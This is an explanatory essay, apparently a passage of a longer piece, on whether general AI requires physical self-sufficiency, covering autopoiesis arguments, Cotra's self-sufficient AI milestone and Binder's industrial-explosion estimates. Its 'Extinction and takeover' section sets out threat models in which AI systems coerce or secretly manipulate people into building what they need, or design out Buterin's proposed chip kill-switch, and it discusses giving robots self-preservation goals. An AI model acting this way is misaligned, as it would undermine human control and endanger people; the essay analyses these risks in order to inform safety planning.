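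Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. If OpenAI's product includes the memory features of the second harness, the 99.9% score is a better guide to the product. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because the harness stays the same. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that, awkwardly, when whole systems are tested, the same model counts as more intelligent after someone improves its harness. They compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone gave them a calculator.

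Either score is strong evidence that Astra can learn in unfamiliar situations. Bennett wrote in 2025 that models built mainly by increasing scale, such as GPT-4, would always struggle with novelty. Astra's results count against that prediction if Astra is such a model, but it may not be, since Bennett had already classed one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models as a hybrid.

But a system that succeeds at unfamiliar games may still lack human-level ability in other areas. Hendrycks and colleagues also test hearing, factual knowledge and memory for recent experiences, among other things. They warn that developers can hide a lack of long-term memory by giving a model more room for temporary information. Preserving a model's reasoning during a game might help it win without helping it remember the game a month later. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that the systems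 in the 2025 study failed this broader test. That study scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the result may not hold for Astra.

A reader can interpret either score without knowing who maintains Astra's servers. The same hardware could run the same model equally well whether people or robots installed it.

### Five cases compared

The table below applies the three kinds of definition to five cases, ignoring the requirement that the thing be artificial. The last column follows Ellen's 2023 definition, which requires that the thing learn and act across many domains, and that it sustain itself and make replacements without outside help.

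| Case | Cognitive tasks | Physical tasks as well | Self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium | No | No | No: it reproduces but lacks the range of abilities |
| One human | Yes | Usually: a paralysed person would fail if the test required using one's own hands | No: people depend on others for food, tools and medicine |
| Humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it may rely on other living things |
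| GPT-6 Astra | Disputed | Not shown: ARC-AGI-3 consists of computer games | No: people maintain its hardware and supply chain |
| A fully automated economy | Uncertain: it could consist of many narrow systems | Uncertain: it does physical work but might fail in a strange kitchen | Yes, if it keeps learning across domains |

The human and the automated economy are clearer examples of the separation than the bacterium. A person has general intelligence but isn't self-sufficient, and an economy of narrow machines that kept learning could meet even Ellen's full definition.

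Some of the entries depend on disputed assumptions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial, because different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly but are poor at long-term planning. On her view, even the "yes" for one human is wrong. But most people who argue about AGI assume that humans have general intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that excludes every individual human.

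Humanity is the only case that can clearly do both cognitive and physical tasks and also comes close to self-sufficiency. Ellen's condition may therefore seem natural to someone who pictures general intelligence as a civilisation, but it will seem strange to someone who pictures one clever person. The difference also affects what would count as progress for Astra. Better software might settle the dispute over Astra's cognitive abilities, but Astra would still need robots, factories and mines to become self-sufficient.

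## The argument from biology that general intelligence needs a self-maintaining body

Under most definitions, an AI can be general even if people maintain its hardware, but that doesn't mean such a system can be built. Some biologists and cognitive scientists think it can't, at least with ordinary computers. They argue that general intelligence arises from the work living things do to stay alive, so a system that does none of this work can't have it. If they are right, general intelligence requires self-maintenance, even under definitions that don't mention it.

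### How a cell makes itself

Autopoiesis is the process by which a living thing continually produces the parts that make it up. Two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, developed the idea in the early 1970s. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains it with the example of a single cell, which has to do three jobs at once:

- *Making molecules.* The cell turns nutrients into proteins, fats and other large molecules.
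- *Maintaining its interior.* It keeps its internal chemistry within narrow limits, because proteins fold into working shapes only under the right conditions.
- *Controlling its boundary.* Its membrane lets nutrients in and waste out.

Each job depends on the others. The cell builds its membrane from fats, makes those fats with proteins that need the right chemistry, and would lose that chemistry without the membrane. Jaeger calls this mutual dependence "organisational closure". A cell has it even though its food comes from outside, and it isn't a percentage, as a lunar factory's closure is. Biologists and computer scientists are still working on the idea. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) connects it with the origins of mind.

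A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. But the flame doesn't make the wax or the wick, so it isn't autopoietic. A computer isn't autopoietic either, because it makes none of its own parts.

### From survival to relevance

The argument from autopoiesis to general intelligence goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself, and it dies if it stops.
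2. Some things therefore help it and others harm it. Sugar is good for a bacterium and a toxin is bad for it, and nobody had to assign those values.
3. What helps or harms a living thing determines what it needs to notice.
4. Real situations have far more features than anyone could check, and problems rarely come with a clear statement of what to solve. Dealing with them takes a sense of what matters.
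5. Nothing is good or bad for a machine that doesn't produce itself. It has to rely on the goals, categories and data its designers chose, and it can't get beyond them.
6. General intelligence includes dealing with open-ended problems, so such a machine can't have it.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) develops the argument's steps about relevance. It distinguishes a "small world", in which every problem has a precise definition, from a "large world", in which most problems don't. Chess is a small world because the rules fix the pieces and the legal moves. A household is a large world because a strange smell in the kitchen could mean burnt toast, a gas leak or nothing important. What matters also depends on the body. Water is syrupy to a single-celled paramecium, which has to drill its way through, but not to a porpoise.

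Jaeger and colleagues argue that no program can fully solve the problem of relevance. A program can search for the relevant features of a situation only if something has already determined where it should search. Choosing where to search would require another search, and so on without end.

This is a good argument against explaining all judgement as a search, but it applies to animals too. Animals avoid the endless series because they are born with habits they can use without first choosing them. Jaeger and colleagues describe a bacterium's movement towards sugar as one of these habits, which evolved by trial and error over many generations and involves no awareness. Training also gives an AI model habits it can act on without first searching for what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that people chose the target of the training, whereas the bacterium's target is its own survival.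 That difference is real, but the endless series doesn't show that habits from one source make a system better at noticing what matters than habits from the other.

The step from survival to goals has a similar gap. Many human goals, such as proving a theorem about prime numbers, have little to do with staying alive. Jaeger calls survival the primary goal of living things but allows for exceptions, including people who die for others. Perhaps people could never have come to care about theorems if their ancestors hadn't first cared about food, but that history of human curiosity wouldn't show that a machine couldn't acquire curiosity another way.

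### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, apply the argument directly to AGI. They use Herbert Roitblat's definition of general intelligence, which includes reasoning, learning, common sense, coping with ambiguity and setting one's own goals. They accept that AI has become impressive at reasoning and learning. Their objection concerns the other abilities, which they think depend on noticing "affordances", the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to someone with a goal. For example, a step is an opportunity to climb.

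Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block. Somebody might use it as a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody could list all its possible uses in advance, and the fact that it works as a paperweight doesn't imply that it can crack a coconut. A planning program could deduce that it can if the program's designers had given it the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues say the program couldn't do so without those facts.

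They then imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only the engine block to help. Throwing the coconuts at a wall doesn't work. The robot might bump into the block and record that it is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that these properties matter more than the fact that it pushed the block to the left. The solution may also take several steps, with no measurable improvement until the last, so the robot would have no rising score to guide it and could succeed only by luck.

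The example shows why random exploration is a poor way to solve unfamiliar problems, but the conclusion that "algorithms cannot jury-rig" is a much stronger claim. Nobody can list every possible English sentence either, yet a program can write sentences that nobody has written before. Roli and colleagues say that this kind of novelty only recombines what the program already contains, like building with Lego bricks. A person can also cut the bricks up or tape them together, which the rules of Lego don't cover.

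But a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block is probably combining things she already knows about hard corners and brittle shells. Roli and colleagues need a way to distinguish her discovery from a machine's recombination without relying on which of them is alive. Otherwise they could dismiss any success by a machine as something its designers had implicitly put there.

The robot's ignorance also makes the example less relevant to current AI. A robot controlled by a language model would start with a lot of written knowledge about tools and coconuts, so it wouldn't have to bump into things at random. Roli and colleagues could fairly reply that people supplied this knowledge, but children also get much of their knowledge from other people. Asking a model about this example would be a poor test, since the 2022 article may be in its training data.

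### How much of its own body a system must make

The main versions of the argument differ in whether a system has to make its own parts or only needs a body that can be harmed. None of them requires a complete industrial supply chain.

Roli and colleagues say that general intelligence requires self-production, because having goals requires an organisation that makes, maintains and repairs itself. Jaeger also requires "software" and "hardware" to be inseparable, as they are in a cell, which uses its genes to make the proteins that read and copy those genes. A computer keeps them separate so that it can run any program, and putting the computer in a robot doesn't change this. He therefore expects AGI, if anyone ever creates it, to come from a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues also leave open the possibility of robots built from living cells.

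Jaeger and colleagues also base relevance on self-production, but their explanation of motivation requires less. They say that a system has no reason to act if it "cannot perish (or at least suffer strain or damage)". That condition alone doesn't rule out motivation in a robot that has a fragile body and can't manufacture it. They might object that engineers installed the robot's concern for its body, so the concern only imitates motivation. But that objection depends on where the concern came from, which the robot's ability to suffer damage doesn't determine.

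Ellen quotes one of their co-authors, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, who said in 2023 that information is relevant to something because that thing is taking care of itself, and "because it is making itself". He added that machines don't really have needs to the degree that they are not autopoietic (self-producing). His remark clearly makes self-production a requirement, but "to the degree" suggests that a machine could meet it partially.

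Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask only that an intelligent machine have a body that is at risk of harm. They want the machine to have self-preservation as its own goal and to regulate its internal condition through homeostasis, as animals do when they keep their temperature within safe limits. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes how this might work. Engineers would make a robot from soft materials containing sensors, so that it could detect a cut in its "skin" and start a program to repair it. The robot would have to look after its skin, but it wouldn't have to make the sensors or the computer.

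Man and Damasio suspect that a robot concerned with its own survival would find creative solutions that nobody had programmed. They regard advanced human thought as an outgrowth of abilities that first evolved to keep bodies alive. This may be right about evolution, but it doesn't follow that machines have to take the same route. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, even though birds evolved to fly that way. Man and Damasio's paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics*, proposes a class of machines, so its claim that these machines would work better across different environments is a prediction.

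Designing a robot to be "vulnerable" departs from the traditional approach to machines, as *Artificial Life, Feeling Machines, and the Text of Deconstruction* (2023) points out in its philosophical discussion of the proposal.

Agency might also come from habits. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) sets three conditions for agency: a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, act by its own norms, and initiate its interactions with the world. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. But the paper adds that a system of habits can also ground agency, because people act on goals beyond biological survival. On this view, a way of behaving might be what has to sustain itself, and it would matter less who makes the body's parts.

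Even the versions that call for self-production require less than Ellen does, because her machinery has to do without people altogether. A tiger in a zoo is autopoietic even though its keepers bring all its food. A machine could likewise make its own parts from materials that people deliver, without mines of its own.

In another respect, Jaeger's condition is harder to meet than Ellen's. Ellen's best example of general AI, a fully automated economy, could fail Jaeger's test because it might run on ordinary digital computers, which Jaeger thinks can never have real agency. Yet in that economy, chips would control the factories that make new chips, much as a cell's proteins help to make new proteins. Jaeger would answer that the code remains isolated from the physics of the chips that run it. That is true of a spreadsheet, but less obviously true of code that controls a chip factory and will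 stop running if the factory fails.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalism is the view that a state counts as mental because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of or how it came about. A functionalist would say that a machine had a sense of relevance if it could ignore distractions, notice unexpected problems and change its aims as well as a person can. On this view, evolution and self-production might explain how people got this ability, but they wouldn't be part of it.

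Much of the disagreement is about whether a simulation of intelligence would itself be intelligent. Simulating a calculation gives a real answer, whereas simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Jaeger thinks agency is like the storm, since an algorithm can imitate it but never have it. He says people could probably even simulate autopoiesis, but the simulation still wouldn't be alive. He may well be right about life, but most of the abilities in cognitive definitions of AGI seem more like calculation, since a good diagnosis is just as useful to a patient if it comes from something that is only imitating a doctor.

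Someone could also accept the biology but reject the conclusion about machines. *Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI* (2020) starts from Maturana and Varela's idea that all living things, even bacteria, have cognition. But it treats cognition as information processing and asks whether AI could "jump over" some of the steps that evolution took.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers a related argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who say AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport replies that they show only that such a model is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. His reply doesn't fully apply to Roli and colleagues, because they claim a limit on all algorithms. But their argument has a similar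 problem, because an AI might not need a perfect model of an organism to be as capable as one.

Roli and colleagues support their claim by citing the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no formal model can capture everything a living system might do. They compare this to Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They concede that Gödel's result hardly ever matters in everyday mathematics, and that people can always extend a model to include a behaviour it missed. If the comparison holds, a machine might lack some possible behaviours of organisms and still do almost everything people want from general AI.

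Functionalists sometimes imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. If the person behaved normally throughout, it would be hard to say when the intelligence had disappeared. Jaeger rejects a similar idea in his paper *The Cyborg Myth*, arguing that people can't seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts over time, according to the notes to a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026). If no artificial part could do everything a neuron does, the neurons couldn't be replaced in the way functionalists imagine. That would be a reason to doubt that people can copy a brain piece by piece, but an AI doesn't have to be a copy of a brain.

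Roli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody might be able to tell a sophisticated imitation from a real agent, and they call it "quite serious". They answer that their account of agency explains more, since it covers how organisms maintain and repair themselves as well as how they pursue goals. This is a reason to use the account in biology, but it doesn't help an employer, or someone worried about AI risk, predict how the imitation would behave differently from a real agent.

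### Giving a machine something to lose

Engineers might also give a machine needs without making it produce itself. The editorial *Narrow and general intelligence* (Markose, Prescott and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a simulated animal that needed heat and water. The animal had to balance these needs in several settings, including an open field modelled on rodent experiments. Its control system kept them in balance even when the surroundings made this difficult.

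The experiment shows that software can manage competing needs without a physical body. It doesn't show that having needs makes software more generally intelligent. The programmers also chose the needs, and Markose and colleagues raise this concern about another paper, in which simple networks learned to find food, imitate logic gates and balance a pole. They ask how an AI that learns preassigned tasks could achieve AGI, which people usually expect to choose its own goals.

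Many of the editors believe the generality of human intelligence comes from the need to stay alive in changing and often hostile conditions. Like Man and Damasio, they stress keeping the body viable, which doesn't obviously require a machine to make its own parts.

Giving machines a stake in their own survival could also make them dangerous. Roli and colleagues say that an AGI able to choose its own goals might be uncontrollable, which they think would defeat the purpose of building a beneficial technology. Man and Damasio are more hopeful and suggest giving such robots empathy, so that the feelings of others would affect their own. If general intelligence doesn't need this self-interest, developers could avoid the risk by leaving it out.

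### What the performance of current models shows

AI models that don't maintain their own physical parts have become much more capable since Roli and colleagues published their argument. This progress doesn't refute the argument's claim that a machine's goals always come from somebody else, because the argument allows for a great deal of imitation. Roli and colleagues accept that computers may gain "quite impressive and general abilities" without becoming AGI. Jaeger says algorithms may outperform people at specific tasks, and Jaeger and colleagues say programs can superficially mimic the process of finding what is relevant.

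But this allowance makes the argument less important for the dispute about general AI. If a machine could do every task in a cognitive definition of AGI by imitation, the argument would still rule out a machine with goals of its own, but not AGI in that sense.

Other parts of the argument do include predictions about performance. Roli and colleagues say that algorithms can't improvise or change perspective. Jaeger wrote in 2023 that there had been very little progress in 70 years on common sense, ambiguity and ill-defined situations, and that he saw no realistic prospect of this changing soon. Later systems have done better than he expected. Language models often make sensible guesses about what a vague request means, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. Jaeger could still call those games a small world, because their designers fixed the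 possible actions and decided what counted as winning.

Some of the criticism misses the point as well. Roli and colleagues say that an AI's inputs completely determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from the "historicity" of its internal organisation. *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that "historicity" is an obscure word for memory, and that language models have plenty of memory in their trained weights and in the text they are working on. The post is right that a model's past affects what it does, and Roli and colleagues' claim is too strong. But they mean a history in which the system built and maintained its own organisation, and a model's weights come from training that people set up.

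Engineers have also started to borrow from the theory. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns relevance realisation into computational principles for organising very large amounts of information. It cites Jaeger and colleagues, who say that no algorithm can fully capture the process. These positions are compatible because a partial imitation may be useful, but that makes it harder to find the limit of what algorithms can capture.

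In the podcast notes from July 2026, Jaeger emphasises the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. This is a better claim to test than a general denial that machines can be intelligent. Researchers could put an AI in a real workshop or laboratory with equipment designed after its training ended, and give it no specific task. If it repeatedly found problems that experts thought worth solving, and improvised with the equipment about as well as skilled people do, that would be strong evidence against the argument. The researchers would have to agree beforehand on what counted as improvising, so that nobody could later explain the success away. Failure would be weaker evidence for the argument, since the AI might only need better training.

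Another experiment could separate the versions of the argument by comparing three robots with the same AI model and training. People would maintain the first robot and hide its condition from the model. The second could suffer damage and would have to protect itself, and the third would also make its own replacement parts. If the second robot coped better with unfamiliar problems than the first, that would support Man and Damasio's prediction. Only better performance by the third than the second would suggest that making one's own parts adds to general intelligence.

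## Self-sufficiency as a separate milestone, and when it is expected

An AI may be able to think without making its own parts, but people could still want to know when machines will be able to do both. Someone who worries about human extinction, for instance, has reason to care when machines will stop needing people, whether or not those machines are called AGI. Buterin defined AGI as this independence, while Cotra gave it a separate name and tried to estimate when it would arrive.

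### Buterin's definition and Cotra's milestone

In a post on X in December 2024, Buterin defined AGI as AI that, given a robot body, could continue civilisation after all humans had disappeared. Coinlive and ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reproduce the post in slightly different words but agree on its content. He believes the definition captures a difference that many people already sense between AGI and the AI they are used to, which he describes as the difference between a self-sufficient form of life and a tool that constantly relies on human input.

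He has another test for superintelligence, which an AI passes once human involvement no longer adds anything to the results. He says this happened in chess only within the past decade. People still build and repair the computers that play chess, so he evidently doesn't count maintenance as a contribution. An AI could therefore be superintelligent by his standards if human advice only made its decisions worse, yet fall short of AGI if it couldn't keep a power station running. Most people would expect AI to reach AGI before superintelligence.

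*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes an alternative milestone to AGI, a self-sufficient AI population that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra proposed it after the commentator Dean Ball claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She disagreed, partly because the model couldn't yet manage a profitable vending machine, but she didn't think the dispute was very interesting because "AGI" is so vague that people can keep weakening its definition.

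Cotra calls this similar to Buterin's definition, but hers depends on deployment as well as capability. A model that could run every mine and chip factory might qualify as AGI under his definition, but it wouldn't be part of a self-sufficient population until companies had built the robots and put it to work. She considers this an advantage because she wants a forecast to reveal when someone agrees that AI could do every job in a chip factory but doubts that companies would let it.

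Her version is also easier to check, at least in principle, because it depends on whether the number of AI copies is growing. "Civilisation" might include courts, schools and concerts, and it is unclear which of these an AI would have to continue with nobody left to use them.

### What the AI systems would have to do

Two of Cotra's conditions, upkeep and making more copies, already require the whole production chain, from mines to power stations. To keep growing, according to Planned Obsolescence, the AI systems would also need new sources of energy and raw materials whenever the old ones ran short. They would probably have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps protect themselves from geomagnetic storms, solar disturbances that can damage power grids. Cotra expects this to take science well beyond what people know now. She suggests the hardware might eventually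 consist of microscopic machines, rather like bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

These conditions apply over very different periods. Repairs to the power supply can't wait a month, while a shortage of copper might take generations to matter. Her milestone also requires growth, which makes it stricter than self-sufficiency alone. Machines that replaced every worn part forever but never increased in number would need no people, yet they wouldn't meet her definition. They might also get by on existing technology for much longer, since growth uses up the resources that are easiest to get.

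In another respect, her standard is low, because a self-sufficient AI civilisation would only need to copy the AI systems that already exist. She expects it to train much more capable successors quickly, but doesn't require this.

Cotra expects a period in which nobody knows whether the milestone has been reached. AI systems would do most of the research and robots would be common, but people would still do odd tasks, and it wouldn't be clear how hard those people would be to replace. A factory could send its staff home for a month to find out, but stored parts would hide its dependence on suppliers who were still at work. The supply chain might run without a safety inspector who is there every day, but fail without a technician who repairs a fault that occurs once every five years.

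In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss a way to measure progress through this period. Cotra works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Lee writes Understanding AI. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole production chain and track how many people the existing AI systems need. She guesses that today they need tens of millions.

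She also suggests easier milestones, such as an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled workers, whom it directs through cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that AI could direct a whole society in this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone in it, if people would put up with it. But he thinks it would still need tens of millions of workers, because the remaining tasks would be scattered around the world. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the other 1%. He adds that if an AI needed only a thousand people, it could probably use bad robots instead and keep repairing or replacing them. If he is right, the number of people needed might stay high for a long time and then fall quickly to zero.

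### What the AI systems would inherit

Both thought experiments remove the people and leave everything else in place, so the AI systems would start with power stations, data centres, warehouses full of spare parts and many half-finished products. These stocks would give them time to learn any tasks they couldn't yet do.

Suppose the AI systems can't yet make some essential item. Let S be how long existing supplies of it will last, and T how long it will take to start production. They get through only if

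T < S

for every essential item. The most urgent shortage can therefore decide the outcome, even if the AI systems have plenty of everything else.

Lee offers an example of a long T. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. The workers have never written down much of what they know, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

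At the illustrative failure rate of 9% a year used earlier, about a sixth of today's GPUs would still work after 20 years. A smaller AI population running on those chips might still be capable enough to start making new ones, but only if it had electricity throughout. A coal-fired power station might have a few weeks of fuel in its yard, so the AI systems would need to run coal mines and railways almost immediately. Otherwise they might lose power long before they solved chip-making, even if they could have solved it within 20 years.

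Cotra has two replies about tacit knowledge. Companies might already have trained AI systems to do the workers' jobs, because automating those jobs would be profitable. Otherwise, the AI systems might be clever enough to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Trial and error would require enough stock to last through the mistakes, whereas prior training would help even if stocks were small.

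Letting the AI systems inherit this much seems reasonable, because people inherit their tools too, and a human born into an empty wilderness couldn't continue civilisation either. The inheritance is a problem only if the AI systems never learn to replace it. A population that lived for 50 years on abandoned steel and stored chips would look self-sufficient for most of that time, even if it couldn't make more of either.

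"Indefinitely" is meant to exclude such cases, but nobody can observe an indefinite period. Cotra has in mind growth until the AI systems reach hard physical limits, perhaps after they have colonised space, and she writes of "centuries" in her own forecast. A more practical test would be whether the machines had made at least one working replacement for every kind of part they used, including the parts of their factories, without running down their stocks. Passing it would be strong evidence of independence, though a rare disaster could still end that independence, just as one could end human civilisation.

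### Extinction and takeover

Cotra chose self-sufficiency as her milestone partly because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. AI systems that killed every human before they could sustain themselves would eventually shut down too. Ellen's theory of substrate-needs convergence concerns the long period after machines become self-sufficient, whereas Cotra is also interested in how they might become so.

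Her argument applies only to a careful AI that wants to survive. An AI that didn't care about surviving, or wrongly believed it could survive without people, could still cause human extinction before becoming self-sufficient.

Cotra thinks AI systems might also take over before they are self-sufficient, and keep firm control of the world while people still did essential physical work for them, much as human rulers have always depended on farmers. They could also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed, possibly in secret, as happens in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. She therefore warns against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before adopting safety measures.

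The risk of a takeover also depends on how many people an AI needs. Coercing tens of millions of workers in many countries without anyone noticing would be very hard. If the number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, Cotra says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. The risk could therefore rise well before anyone was sure that the AI no longer needed any workers.

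Buterin would rather nobody built independent AI. In *d/acc* (2025), published soon after his post, he calls for "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of self-sustaining intelligent life. He reasons that a tool that regularly responds to its user wouldn't cause a catastrophe unless the user wanted one. He also suggests making users legally liable for harm, so that they would demand AI they could control.

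If liability weren't enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could be designed to stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. This would deliberately make AI depend on people. The requirement would work best while people controlled chip production, because AI systems that ran their own chip factories could leave it out of the next design. Yamakawa's suggestion that people use their physical abilities as leverage would also become less effective once AI systems could run those factories.

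### Cotra's dates and Lee's

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thought that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AI population could probably sustain itself and keep growing. She acknowledged that many people who believe AGI has already arrived would find this absurd.

Her forecast relies on the outcome reading of "requires", in which broad cognitive ability leads in practice to self-sufficient machinery. She expects AI to become much more capable while companies automate physical production. She estimates that adoption would lag capability by no more than a couple of years, partly because the AI industry's culture welcomes new technology and partly because the industry is regulated more lightly than businesses that deal directly with consumers. AI companies are already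 automating their own research, and they could buy or build up suppliers that automated too slowly. She also expects earlier AI systems to have taken over much of the chain by then, which would make the last generation easier to install.

These are good reasons to expect quick adoption inside AI companies and perhaps chip factories, but they are less convincing for the mines and chemical plants further back in the supply chain. Clara Collier, the interviewer, asked about these suppliers because a company might have little incentive to train an AI for each of their tasks. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would probably do the work. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because they trained on a broad range of text, and she expects something similar for physical tasks. That could happen, but language models could learn from the internet,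 and robots have no comparable record of what physical tasks such as repairing a pump feel like.

Lee gives much later dates. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. He also sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology has usually spread more slowly than people expected. Six years before the interview, he watched Starship's small delivery robots at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed close to being everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't think any major breakthrough was missing. The robots had to become more reliable and easier to repair, people had to look after them, and the profit on each delivery was small. Self-driving cars were similar: Waymo's software handled about 99%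 of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining failures would take to fix.

He expects humanoid robots to need another 10 to 20 years after the first prototype with all the necessary human abilities, because manufacturers would then have to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. He doesn't think anyone is close to building that prototype. Human hands have many touch sensors, move very precisely and heal when cut. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days.

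Cotra suspects that current humanoids' "brains" limit them more than their bodies do. If she is right, robots, including those already built, could become useful soon after their AI improved. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do a lot, especially if engineers redesigned equipment with bigger knobs.

They also disagree about the incentive to automate chip factories. Lee isn't sure replacing the workers would make a factory much faster, and he suspects machines already do most of the routine tasks. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed what TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer, can supply, which would make building more factories very profitable. Collier added that the United States has too few people with the right training. This shortage strengthens the incentive to automate, but it doesn't make the jobs easier to automate. If the missing workers are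 experts in rare faults, their jobs may be among the last that a robot can learn.

Lee would revise his forecast based on the number of humanoids, what they can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that specialised machines were doing most of each job and people were still doing the rest. Cotra would count progress by specialised machines too, as long as they took over more of the chain. The planned output of UBTECH's Liuzhou factory is some evidence for a shorter forecast, but Lee would also need repair records, which robot makers rarely publish.

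Cotra mentions another possible path, without humanoids, in which superintelligent AI systems direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find something, though it could take decades. This path is much harder to forecast because there is no production trend to extend. It still affects Cotra's dates because she isn't willing to give it a very low probability.

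### How fast robots and factories could multiply

The number of robots could grow very quickly if robots helped build more robots. Cotra says companies may be making about 10,000 humanoids a year. If annual production doubled every year, it would reach about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. If it doubled every two years, reaching 100 million would take almost 27 years. A one-year difference in doubling time therefore accounts for much of the gap between forecasts like Cotra's and Lee's.

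In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates the doubling time for a whole economy. He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy ore and electricity, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry uses. The most recent detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017.

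Binder replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy also has to produce. He then uses a method of von Neumann's to calculate how fast the economy could expand if it reinvested its output. He finds that output would double roughly once a year, or in well under two years if the calculation includes construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

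The present economy grows far more slowly than an automated one could because people can't manufacture workers. A second factory is of little use if nobody is available to staff it. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. In an automated economy, a new factory could come with new robots to run it.

Growth would be slower at first, since very few robots exist. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, because investors would divert materials and machinery from other uses. Early robot production could thus grow faster than the robots could copy themselves, as long as the old economy supplied the parts.

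Binder measures time from the point when AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive price, so he gives no date for self-sufficiency. He assumes that such an AI could operate robots and argues that the hardware is already good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks. This is good evidence that a clever controller can do skilled work with crude hands, which supports Cotra's side of the argument about brains and bodies. It is less relevant to Lee's other concern, how long a robot lasts.

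A robot's value depends heavily on how long it lasts, but it could be worth buying even if it lasted far less than a human working life. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it broke beyond repair after one week, it would have done only about $5,000 worth of work, compared with more than $260,000 worth if it lasted a year. These figures leave out electricity, computing and repairs, and a robot that worked at half a person's speed would take twice as long to pay for itself. Binder also finds that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the growth rate, and robots that wore out ten times sooner should have a roughly similar effect.

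A bigger problem for self-sufficiency is that machines may not be able to do every task. Binder considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. He argues that workers could move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects somebody to have automated the last tasks by then.

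This is a strong answer to doubts about rapid growth, but an industrial explosion doesn't have to produce a self-sufficient AI population. Growth could continue with enough human workers to do the remaining tasks, whereas a self-sufficient population would need none. Growth might even hide this dependence on people, since companies would have less reason to automate a task that plenty of newly available workers could do.

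Researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, give similar estimates in *The industrial explosion*. In the first stage, AI would direct human workers and raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Fully autonomous robot factories would follow, able to copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, and nanotechnology would come last. Because people do the physical work throughout the first stage, output could rise tenfold before the machinery became any less dependent on them.

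Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, go further and discuss a case for weekly doubling. Doubling every week would mean growing about a thousandfold in ten weeks, so they also have to consider limits on natural resources. It would require very different machinery from today's factories, and the 2017 tables can't be used to estimate it.

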